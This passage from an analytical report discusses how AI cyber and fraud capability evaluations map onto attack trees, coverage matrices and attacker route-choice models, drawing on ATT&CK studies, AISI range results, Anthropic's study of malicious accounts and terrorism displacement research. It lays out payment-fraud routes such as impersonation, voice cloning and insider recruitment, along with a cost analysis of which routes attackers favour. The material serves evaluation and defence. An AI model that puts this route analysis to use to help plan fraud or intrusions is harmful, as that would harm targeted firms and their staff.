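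Adding S9 (getting in through an outside bookkeeper) and S10 (buying a stolen login) back to the tree lowers step coverage to 5 of 10 (50%) and route coverage to 1 of 7 (14%), because neither step has a test. A test of S6 would raise route coverage to 3 of 7.

A route's grade is the grade of its least tested step. R1 has grade 1 because the only test of S8 is a quiz. If the evaluators required at least an isolated task, step coverage of the original tree would fall to 4 of 8, and route coverage would fall to zero because S8 is on every route. They should report coverage at each grade, or at least state the lowest grade they counted.

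A route can also count as "fully tested" even if no one has run it from start to finish. The table should therefore have a column for each route, filled in only when a test runs the whole route. In this example, every route column is empty.

An argument that the model is safe because it is incapable depends instead on the blocking sets. On either version of the tree, {S8} is the only minimal blocking set whose steps all have tests, because all the others include S6 or S7. The argument would have to rely on the model failing a quiz about financial crime, and the fraudster may be able to do S8 without the model.

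### Broad mappings by AI developers

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed early mapping at Google DeepMind. They began with over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attacks, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or skill from attackers, and selected 50 private hacking challenges that tested the abilities needed at those stages.

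The model they tested in March 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50:

| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Strawman (a check that the model follows basic instructions) | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

These scores are now only of historical interest, but the way the team grouped them is still useful. The model passed 40% of the tests of operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. A single average over all 50 challenges would have hidden this difference. Rodriguez and colleagues observed that other evaluations had focused heavily on exploitation and often overlooked evasion.

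They also published a table of representative techniques that the challenges covered, grouped into seven phases from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. It has 32 entries, including eight under exploitation and three under installation. But it doesn't show which challenge tests which technique, so a reader can't tell whether the tested steps form a complete route. A few entries, such as "Domain controller" (a kind of server), aren't techniques.

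A more serious gap in the table is that none of the 32 entries involves deceiving a person, even though phishing is one of the seven typical attacks. The challenges might still provide useful evidence about the technical parts of a phishing attack, but they would leave S2, S3 and S4 blank for the payment fraud.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave more general advice in February 2026: developers should "consider explicitly mapping threat models to capability evaluations". Its report lists six areas that cyber evaluations cover, including social engineering. Fraud is within scope for at least one member, Meta, which has a threshold for widespread economic damage from scams.

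The advice is sensible but weak, because "consider" doesn't commit anyone to anything and the Frontier Model Forum doesn't specify a format or a way to grade the tests. Its example maps the feasibility of a whole threat model, rather than of each step, to scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. Fixing bugs may be related to S5, exploiting unpatched software, but a model that was very bad at fixing bugs could still write to a clerk or help recruit one.

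The report also recommends setting out "kill chains", which it defines as the sequence of steps an attacker must take. A single kill chain describes one route and omits the alternatives.

### One long chain in depth

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested one attack in much greater depth. Its range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a network with four subnetworks and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

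In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

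A completed run would fill 32 columns of a coverage matrix at grade 3, as well as the column for that route, because each step had to produce what the next one needed. It would not reach grade 4, because the networks in AISI's ranges are "small" and "undefended", according to CyberScoop.

An attempt that stalls at step 17 has tested only steps 1 to 17. The model might be good at step 30 but never get there. For each model, evaluators should therefore enter grade 3 only for the steps it attempted, and test the later ones separately by starting the model partway along the chain.

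The range covers one route, however well a model does on it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes an attack that includes reconnaissance, exploitation, theft of login details and movement between machines. The description includes no step in which the model has to deceive or recruit a person. An attacker who wanted the same data might start by doing either, so an attack tree for stealing the data would need branches that the range doesn't test.

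AISI therefore also needs broader tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's set of 95 narrow tasks, which cover skills such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. At that point, only GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had ever finished The Last Ones. GPT-5.4 passed about half of the expert tasks but had not completed the chain in AISI's tests. Someone with only narrow-task scores should therefore fill in the step columns at grade 2 and leave the route columns blank.

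## What coverage counts fail to show

Once a coverage matrix exists, somebody will want to quote its total. People in computer security have more experience with this mistake than people in AI evaluation, because companies have advertised their ATT&CK coverage for years.

### One technique, many procedures

Endpoint detection products watch an organisation's computers for signs of an attack, largely by using rules that describe suspicious activity. Analysts tag most of these rules with ATT&CK techniques, so a vendor can count the tags and advertise the share of techniques it covers. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined how meaningful that share is. They compared the tags on 2,251 rules from three commercial products, as of October 2022, with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK.

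| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques with any rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Techniques with a rule the vendor rates high-risk | No risk rating | 25% | 26% |

The risk rating combines how likely an alert is to be real with how much damage the attack could do. About half of the techniques that Splunk and Elastic covered had no rule with a high rating, so a busy analyst would probably look at those alerts last. A coverage count also includes each covered technique only once, even though roughly one in ten had a single rule and Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique.

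The tags are unreliable for counting. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats (such as a piece of malware, a software flaw or a criminal group) for which at least two of the products had specific rules. The products agreed on 37 of the 296 technique labels, or 12.5%, and for 19 of the threats no two products shared a label. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, since a criminal group uses many techniques and two vendors may have written rules for different ones.

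Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a standard Windows tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic tagged its rule with a technique under Command and Control, while Splunk chose one under Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic would think the attacker was trying to control the computer, while an analyst using Splunk would think the attacker was stealing data.

Neither label is clearly wrong. A MITRE staff member told Virkud and colleagues that such diversity might even be a good thing. That seems fair when a label is meant to help explain an alert, but the diversity is bad for a coverage figure, because the same rule fills a different cell depending on who tagged it.

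The problem arises because a technique is a broad description, while attackers use particular procedures. In an attack tree, the technique is an OR node and the procedures are its children. Success at one procedure shows that a model can perform the technique in some way, though perhaps not in a way that would work on this victim, and failure rules out only that procedure.

Suppose there are eight distinct ways to carry out a technique and a model can do exactly one of them. If testers try two of the eight at random, there is a 75% chance (7/8 × 6/7) that they miss the one the model can do. They would then record that they had tested the technique twice and that the model had failed both times.

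Adding more tests of the same procedure doesn't help. SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024) similarly argues that if two tools do the same thing and a detection rule catches only one, the rule detects the tool and not the behaviour. The fifty-one supplier messages have this weakness, because a model that fails all of them might still write a convincing message from a manager.

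### Count the distinct ways and grade the evidence

MITRE already warns ATT&CK users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. A project at its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, called Summiting the Pyramid, gives them something better to do. The project takes its name from David Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, which ranks the signs of an attack by how much it costs the attacker to change them. The first version, from 2023, grades a detection rule by the kind of sign it looks for. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense uses five levels:

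| Level | What the rule looks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Details the attacker can change at almost no cost |
| 2 | Features of a tool the attacker brings with him |
| 3 | Features of a tool that was already on the system |
| 4 | Behaviour that some ways of performing the technique require |
| 5 | Behaviour that every way of performing it requires |

Many rules look for several signs at once. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* explains that a rule that needs sign A *and* sign B gets the lower of the two signs' levels, because the attacker can escape it by avoiding either one. A rule that needs A *or* B gets the higher level, because he has to avoid both. The same reversal turns routes into blocking sets. The one exception is that two signs at level 4 count as level 5 if together they cover every way of performing the technique.

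The newest version counts the implementations of each technique. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, defines an "implementation" as a distinct way of carrying out a technique, ignoring incidental details such as the exact command an attacker typed. If an organisation's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, coverage of that technique is 2/8, but a chart that colours techniques green or red would show it as green.

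However, these eight are only the known methods. The Center compiled its catalogue from ATT&CK and a public library of attack tests, using a language model for much of the sorting, so a method missing from both would probably not be counted. Virkud and colleagues raise the same problem with measuring coverage by procedure, because ATT&CK includes only verified procedures and is not meant to list them all.

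AI evaluators can use the same count with little change. For S2 (writing a convincing message), they might list four people the fraudster could pose as: a supplier, a manager, a bank official and a tax inspector. They would then enter "grade 2, 1 of 4" in the cell for the supplier tests. The four need separate columns in the matrix only if their results differ.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid testing every implementation. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) advises defenders to look for a "spanning set", a set of signs that will appear however the attacker carries out the technique. The equivalent for an evaluator is an ability that every implementation needs. If a model can't write a coherent business letter, it will fail at S2 whoever the fraudster pretends to be. Such failures are strong evidence, but capable models rarely fail at anything so basic.

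The grading is harder to transfer to AI tests, because the Center designed its levels for detection rules. Evaluators can still ask how small a change would reverse a result. If a model refuses to write the message but complies when the user rewords the request, the refusal is about as robust as a level 1 rule. If the model fails at every known implementation, even with good tools and many attempts, the result is much more robust. Evaluators should record which changes they tried rather than assign a number from 1 to 5, because nobody has established that AI tests can be graded that precisely.

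### Breadth is a weak sign of danger

Even with better evidence in each cell, readers may be tempted to judge danger by counting cells. An attacker who uses AI for thirty techniques sounds more dangerous than one who uses it for ten, as does a model that can perform thirty techniques rather than ten.

Guru and colleagues, in their study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, compared breadth with an estimate of danger. They summarised what each account had done and mapped the summaries onto version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques and sub-techniques. They also gave each account a risk score out of 100:

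- **Threat, up to 35 points:** the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points:** how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for interfaces that let it act automatically.
- **Impact, up to 30 points:** the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.27 gives about 0.07, so differences in the number of techniques account for only about 7% of the variation in the scores.

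The number of techniques an account used was a weak guide to its risk or to the attacker's skill. The espionage group that scored the full 100 points, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

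Which techniques the accounts used mattered more. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Malware development, which 560 accounts used, hardly distinguished the dangerous accounts from the rest. Rare techniques don't seem to explain the danger either. TechTarget reports that Verizon found uncommon techniques made up less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions, but Verizon used an earlier cut of Anthropic's data, so its report is not independent confirmation.

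The sample limits what can be concluded from the 0.27 correlation. All the accounts come from one company and belong to attackers it caught. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map the attackers' techniques, which probably excludes some attackers who left few traces. Sampling only malicious accounts can also make a correlation look weaker than it would be among users in general.

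Anthropic devised the score, and Claude graded one part of it, the attackers' technical sophistication. When Guru and colleagues removed that part, the ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.96), and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. This is reassuring about Claude's grades, but Anthropic's classifiers and investigators supplied much of the rest of the score. GTG-1002's score is also less surprising because the formula awards points for automation and impact, and the group ran an automated campaign that broke into government systems. An independent measure of the damage each attacker did would be a better test.

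The study also measures what criminals used a model for, not what a model can do, so it is only indirect evidence about a table of test results. The payment tree gives a better reason to distrust breadth, and it doesn't depend on anyone's risk score. Success at two steps can be enough for the fraud, and failure at S8 alone blocks every route.

### Steps that work alone and steps that work together

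An AI agent linked GTG-1002's techniques together by exploring the victims' networks, deciding what to examine next, and using login details from one stage to get further at the next. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final download of data.

All 13,873 observations fitted existing entries in version 18 of ATT&CK, but none of those entries described this kind of orchestration. Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to add categories for it, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. Version 20 has since added AI-enabled techniques, so the gap in version 18 may not exist in later versions.

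A new identifier for "orchestration" would help investigators describe campaigns, but it would help evaluators less, because a tick beside it would not show which steps a model had joined together.

Virkud and colleagues note that defenders' detection rules usually describe isolated events, so they can miss an attack that is recognisable only as a chain of events. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) added a method for linking detections of techniques that tend to occur together.

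Some arithmetic shows how much a table of separate steps can leave out. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and the steps are independent. The chance of finishing the chain is then the chance for one step multiplied by itself once for each step. If the model can notice a failure and try that step once more, the chance for each step rises, for example from 95% to 99.75%:

| Success at each attempt | Length of chain | One try per step | Two tries per step |
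|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 steps | 51% | 88% |
| 80% | 32 steps | 0.08% | 27% |
| 95% | 3 steps | 86% | 99% |
| 95% | 32 steps | 19% | 92% |

In the last row, the ability to notice a failure and retry turns a chain that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Tests of single attempts would give 95% in both cases.

In a real attack, a failed attempt may alert somebody, and a model that has misunderstood the network may fail a second time for the same reason. But a model may also abandon a step and find another route. Multiplying the step scores therefore gives neither a reliable maximum nor a reliable minimum for the chance of success, and a low product is poor support for an argument that the model is unable to carry out the attack.

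It is better to test the links between steps. A link test gives the model its own output from one step and asks it to carry on to the next. In the payment tree, for example, the model would have to use the login it obtained in S4 to change the bank details in S6, so the test would show if that login lacked the right permission.

With the bookkeeper and the stolen login included, the payment tree has ten links and seven routes, so the evaluators might as well run all seven routes from start to finish. Testing individual links becomes more useful as the tree grows. The imagined attack with 32 stages and two ways of doing each has over four billion routes but only 31 × 4 = 124 links. A team could test every link, then run a sample of whole routes to catch problems that build up slowly, such as a model failing to use information it found twenty steps earlier.

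### What a blank cell still establishes

The matrix is still useful for showing what has not been tested. "Nobody has tested S6" can be true whether the model is harmless or very dangerous. In the payment example, the blanks under S3, S6 and S7 showed that four of the original five routes had never had a complete set of tests, which an overall risk score for the model could not have shown. Feffer, who criticises coverage charts, accepts that they are useful for seeing where an organisation has mapped its detection rules.

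Labelling errors can make a tested technique look untested. If one mapper files a test under Phishing and another would have filed it under Social Engineering, the Social Engineering cell may be empty even though a relevant test exists. Evaluators should check neighbouring techniques before they report a gap.

Evaluators should also record why each cell is blank. Virkud and colleagues looked for explanations for the 53 techniques that none of the three commercial products covered. The available detection methods were ineffective for 21 of them, and another 13 involved infrastructure that endpoint products are not well placed to monitor. Only two had no apparent explanation. An AI evaluator's blanks will also have different causes. S3 might be blank because the model produces only text, and S7 because nobody has written a test. The blank at S3 still matters if the fraudster can get a voice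 program elsewhere, but it needs a different remedy from the one at S7.

The percentage at the bottom of the table needs the most care. A cyber risk company told Virkud and colleagues that its customers took 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure". A developer that announces it has tested 62.5% of the steps in a fraud should expect people to read the figure the same way. The developer would do better to name the three untested steps beside the percentage.

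## How to choose which untested routes to test first

The evaluators have tested every step of only one of the payment tree's seven routes, and they probably can't test the other six at once. They could reasonably start with the route an attacker would turn to if his first choice became harder, but this makes sense only if attackers do switch routes.

### Do attackers switch?

Most of the evidence comes from studies of terrorism. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by William Landes found that far fewer hijackings followed, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Either the detectors had prevented terrorism or the terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack.

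Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tried to find out which. They took quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, with a separate series for each kind of attack. Their main method, vector autoregression, predicts each series from the recent values of all of them, so it can pick up a fall in one kind of attack that goes with a rise in another. They combined it with intervention analysis, which marks the date of a policy and checks whether the series shifted afterwards. They evaluated six policies, including these three:

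| Policy | What fell | What rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings and diplomatic incidents | Kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations |
| Stronger embassy buildings (long run) | Barricade missions, where attackers hold hostages in a building | Assassinations |
| The Reagan administration's "get tough" laws and its raid on Libya | Nothing noticeable in the long run | Nothing noticeable in the long run |

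The method compares totals and doesn't follow individual groups, so it can't prove that people who would have hijacked planes took up kidnapping instead. But the pattern is what you would expect if many of them did.

Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, explain it with economics. A group divides its limited resources among kinds of attack so that an extra dollar would gain it about as much in any of them. If a government makes one kind more expensive, a dollar gains more in the others, so the group moves resources into them. The new attacks can do more harm than the old ones. Attacks on American embassies had usually injured nobody, but once the buildings were secure, attackers assassinated staff who had left the grounds. Enders and Sandler advise governments to also make every kind of attack harder, for example by limiting terrorists' resources.

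Other researchers are less sure that attackers usually switch to other attacks. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, cite a long tradition of crime prevention research in which displacement is "far from inevitable" and depends on the details of the crime. Sometimes crime even falls in places the new measure was not meant to protect. In the 1993 results, diplomatic incidents similarly fell along with hijackings. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that they *may* push terrorists towards other attacks.

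Attackers also have responses other than switching. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists several, including hiding from a defence, attacking it directly, and putting up with it. A fraudster whose messages stop working might send ten times as many.

So evaluators shouldn't assume that every blocked attacker will take the next route. But testing that route is justified if a fair number of attackers might take it, and the evidence supports at least that.

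### Fixed probabilities for a choice

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran into this problem with its first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in 2006. The assessment covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree, a diagram that follows an attack from the decision to launch it to the casualties. Experts assigned a probability to each branch, including the branches where terrorists choose a target and an agent.

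The National Research Council reviewed the assessment at DHS's request. Its 2008 report recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its deficiencies. The committee reported mathematical errors and needless complexity. Its more basic objection was that experts can reasonably assign a probability to an earthquake, but terrorists observe defences and adjust their plans. For decisions this complex, the committee wanted the probability of each choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input".

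In the payment fraud example, suppose experts estimate that 60% of fraudsters would take R1, the written message, and 10% would take each of the other four original routes. The firm then blocks R1 completely. If the other probabilities stay fixed in the model, it predicts 60% less fraud. But if everyone who would have taken R1 takes R3 instead, the number of attempts doesn't fall at all.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three other members of the committee imagine applying the same method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to planes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This example slightly overstates the problem, since an assessment that adds up every combination of target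 and weapon can still reach a large total. The method does more damage when people use it to rank risks or choose a defence. Parnell makes the point about ranking in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*.

The committee proposed three replacements, which the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 report, describes:

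- **A decision tree.** Wherever the terrorist makes a choice, the model picks the option with the highest expected damage. Chance events keep their probabilities.
- **A defender-attacker-defender model.** The defender invests, the attacker observes the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place.
- **A game-theoretic model.** Both sides choose, and the model lets the consequences vary at random.

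The second of these is the closest to an evaluator's problem. Write d for the defences, a for the attack and m for the response afterwards. The defender is looking for:

minimum over d, of the maximum over a, of the minimum over m, of [damage(d, a) − damage avoided(d, a, m)]

The middle term is the important one. Whenever the defender changes d, the model works out the attacker's best choice again.

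### DHS's reply

DHS didn't accept the objection. In its response to a draft of the report (DHS, 2008), it mainly argued that the experts had already thought about what terrorists want and how they decide, so their probabilities reflected an intelligent adversary. DHS also ran a simpler decision analysis alongside the event tree, which confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities.

DHS also criticised the proposed models for assuming that attackers always choose the most damaging option, because attackers would have to know which option that is. Even the US government, after a decade of modelling, can't always predict this for a biological attack. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists *expect*, which nobody has.

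I think both sides were partly right, but DHS's first argument has a gap. An expert can allow for an attacker's intelligence when estimating how he would behave against today's defences. If the defences change, that estimate is out of date and somebody has to ask the expert again.

The dispute continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They saw no fundamental difference between judging probabilities for terrorism and for natural hazards or engineered systems. Bennett had managed the assessment for DHS. Brown, a member of the committee, replied with a worked example in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011).

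In one example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so the defender concentrates on B.

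Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. If it won't, he switches to A. The expected number of lives saved changes like this:

| Defence | Attacker always chooses B | Attacker checks B first |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Split the budget | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The best defence depends on what the attacker will know when he chooses, even though nobody's estimate of A or B was wrong.

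In the example, checking B raises the attacker's chance of success from 60% to 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), even though nobody has helped him carry out either plan. A model that could tell a fraudster which of his options would work at a particular firm would provide uplift in the same way. Choosing a route isn't a step on the payment tree, so the coverage matrix has no column for it, and evaluators should test it separately.

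### Work out the cheapest route

Adding costs to an attack tree gives a simple model for predicting which route an attacker would choose. In Schneier's version, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs as much as all its children combined.

Schneier applies this to the safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing them. He presumes the $60,000 would go to hiring thugs.

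For the payment fraud, suppose that the steps cost the fraudster these amounts, in thousands of dollars, including any tools or help he has to buy:

| S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 | S8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 4 |

The figures are invented, and the table leaves out S9 and S10 for the moment. Adding up the steps gives the cost of each route:

| Route | Sum | Cost |
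|---|---|---|
| R1: written message | 2 + 3 + 4 | **9** |
| R2: imitated voice | 2 + 15 + 4 | 21 |
| R3: login by deception | 6 + 5 + 4 | 15 |
| R4: unpatched software | 20 + 5 + 4 | 29 |
| R5: insider | 30 + 4 | 34 |

The fraud costs $9,000 by R1. Suppose the firm then trains its staff to question written requests, and a message that gets past them now costs $25,000. R1 rises to $31,000, but the fraudster can take R3 for $15,000, so the cost of the fraud has risen by only $6,000. A firm that looked only at R1 might think the cost had more than tripled. Most of the improvement at S2 was wasted, because once a message cost $9,000, R1 cost as much as R3, and raising the cost of a message further didn't make the fraud more expensive.

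Then a new AI system imitates voices well, and S3, a step that nobody tested, falls from 15 to 3. R2's total is now 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, which equals the lowest total for the fraud before the training.

A safeguard at S8 would have held up better. If the banks made it harder to move the money out, so that S8 cost 10 instead of 4, every route would cost 6 more:

| Safeguard | Cheapest route today | Cheapest route if AI cuts S3 to 3 |
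|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (R1) | 9 (R1 or R2) |
| S2 raised to 25 | 15 (R3) | 9 (R2) |
| S8 raised to 10 | 15 (R1) | 15 (R1 or R2) |

Today the two safeguards look equally good. The difference appears only when a substitute route gets easier, which is also why Enders and Sandler want governments to make every kind of attack harder.

A missing branch makes the fraud look more expensive than it is. If the fraudster could buy a stolen login (S10) for $4,000, R7 would cost 4 + 5 + 4 = 13, and the staff training would have raised the minimum to 13 instead of 15.

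Costs like these are rough guesses, and Schneier warns that they change over time. DHS's objection applies too, because a fraudster may not know which route is cheapest. Evaluators should look at all routes with costs up to, say, twice the lowest estimate, and check whether the ranking changes when they vary the guesses.

### The cheapest route may not be the most profitable

A fraudster presumably cares about what he ends up with as well as what he spends. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, assume that attackers choose the most profitable attack and stay at home if none is profitable. They calculate the expected outcome as:

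Outcome = −cost + p × (gain − penalty if successful) − (1 − p) × penalty if unsuccessful

Here p is the chance of success, and each penalty is an average that allows for the chance of getting caught. In one of their examples, an attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of gaining $150,000. The average penalty is $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure. The outcome is −$14,000 + $14,800 − $900 = −$100, so a rational attacker wouldn't attempt it.

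If AI raised the chance of success from 10% to 11%, the outcome would be −14,000 + 16,280 − 890 = +$1,390. One percentage point is enough to make the attack worthwhile. A test with twenty attempts would be very unlikely to detect such a small change.

Ranking routes by expected profit instead of cost can also change their order. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $100,000, R1 works 10% of the time and R3 works 30% of the time. Ignoring penalties, R1 has an expected profit of $10,000 − $9,000 = $1,000 and R3 has $30,000 − $15,000 = $15,000, so the fraudster should prefer R3 although it costs more.

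The profit calculation needs several guesses per step, while the cost calculation needs only one. Buldas and colleagues acknowledge that the profit calculation also doesn't fit terrorism well, since it is hard to put a price on what terrorists hope to gain. For most teams, it seems sensible to start with costs and estimate the chance of success and profit only for routes with similar costs.

### Filter by attacker, then rank by uplift

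Schneier recommends matching the tree to the attacker. Organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't try bribery or blackmail. An evaluator can set a budget and a list of skills for each attacker in the threat model, then cross out the routes that attacker can't take.

Suppose the lone fraudster has $20,000, and the firm has trained its staff, so R1 costs $31,000. He can afford only R3, since R2 is $1,000 over his budget. Filtering by skill leads to the same conclusion, because he can't imitate a voice or exploit a software flaw. S3 and S5 are expensive because he would have to buy that help. For some harms, nobody would sell it to him, and the evaluators should then cross out the route whatever his budget.

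If they stopped here, they would test only R3. But AI might remove those limits, so they should apply the filter a second time, with each step at the lowest cost they think AI could plausibly bring it down to. Suppose their guesses are 3 for S3, 4 for S4, 8 for S5, 3 for S6 and 27 for S7, with S1 and S8 unchanged:

| Route | Untested step | Cost now | Cost with AI | Within $20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
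| R2: imitated voice | S3 | 21 | 9 | Only with AI |
| R4: unpatched software | S6 | 29 | 15 | Only with AI |
| R3: login by deception | S6 | 15 | 11 | Already |
| R5: insider | S7 | 34 | 31 | No |

The most urgent routes to test are the ones that AI would bring within reach, starting with the cheapest, which puts S3 first, S6 next and S7 last. Counting coverage alone would put S6 first, because testing it completes two routes. A team could defend that order too, particularly since R3 is the route the fraudster would probably take today, but testing another batch of supplier messages would be harder to defend.

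Evaluators have to guess how much AI helps before they have tested it. It is often easier to ask how much it would *have* to help. To bring R5 within $20,000, AI would have to cut the cost of recruiting an insider from $30,000 to $16,000. If anyone on the team can describe how a model might do that, the guess of $27,000 for the cost with AI help was too high. Otherwise, the team can leave S7 until later.

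The ranking can change with the attacker. A gang with $100,000 can already afford all five routes, so AI wouldn't make any of them newly available. But AI might let the gang defraud fifty firms instead of five, so the evaluators would want to know which steps take up most of the gang's time. The evaluators can make one table for each attacker and give priority to steps that rank highly in several tables.

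Brown and Cox also point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision. Before running a test, evaluators can write down what the developer would do after a pass and after a failure. If the developer would do the same thing either way, the evaluators should probably test something else first. By this standard, a test that could overturn an inability argument is worth a lot, even if the route looks unlikely.

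How often criminals have used a technique is a weaker guide, because they will rarely have used a step that AI has only just made easy.

### Fewer numbers, with one for each tactic

A cost tree is manageable for one firm and eight steps, but it is harder to estimate how much damage AI-assisted cybercrime will do in a year. A tree drawn for one firm's network may not represent other firms, and every branch needs its own estimates. Estimating the cost, the chance of success and the effect of AI for each of ATT&CK's 227 techniques would require 681 estimates, without accounting for how the techniques combine.

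Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, use a coarser approach. They built nine models, each for a different kind of attack. Each model lists the ATT&CK tactics that the attack requires and gives each tactic a probability of success. In simplified form, the yearly damage is:

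expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is calculated from the probabilities of the tactics. Murray and colleagues first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability.

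Nine cybersecurity experts answered this for one of the nine models. Using the Delphi method, they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To produce estimates at scale, Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked those answers for implausible values. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from each estimate's range to produce a range for the total damage.

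The main results were:

- In seven of the nine models, AI systems at the level of the time increased the expected damage.
- If AI could reliably do every task in both benchmarks, the damage would be significantly higher again.
- AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.
- All four factors contributed to the increase, and none of them dominated.
- Three tactics gained more from AI than the other eleven: Initial Access, Execution (running malicious code) and Impact (disrupting or destroying systems and data).

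Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and their comparison of human experts with language models supports this advice. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the language models often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. The models also expressed more certainty, and the gap in predicted risk widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about the quantities. It would therefore be a mistake to skip testing another tactic merely because it isn't one of the three.

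The approach still has considerable advantages over capability tests. It connects a test score to an amount of harm and includes factors that no test of a model measures, such as how many people would attempt the attack. Anyone who disagrees with the total can also see which estimate they dispute.

The price is that a single probability for each tactic hides the substitution inside it. Suppose an attacker can get into a firm's systems by phishing, which works 60% of the time, or with a stolen login, which works 50% of the time. He uses phishing, and the rest of the attack succeeds 20% of the time, so his overall chance is 12%. A new safeguard then cuts phishing to 10%:

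| What the analyst assumes | Initial Access | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 60% | 12% |
| Attacker keeps phishing | 10% | 2% |
| Attacker switches to a stolen login | 50% | 10% |

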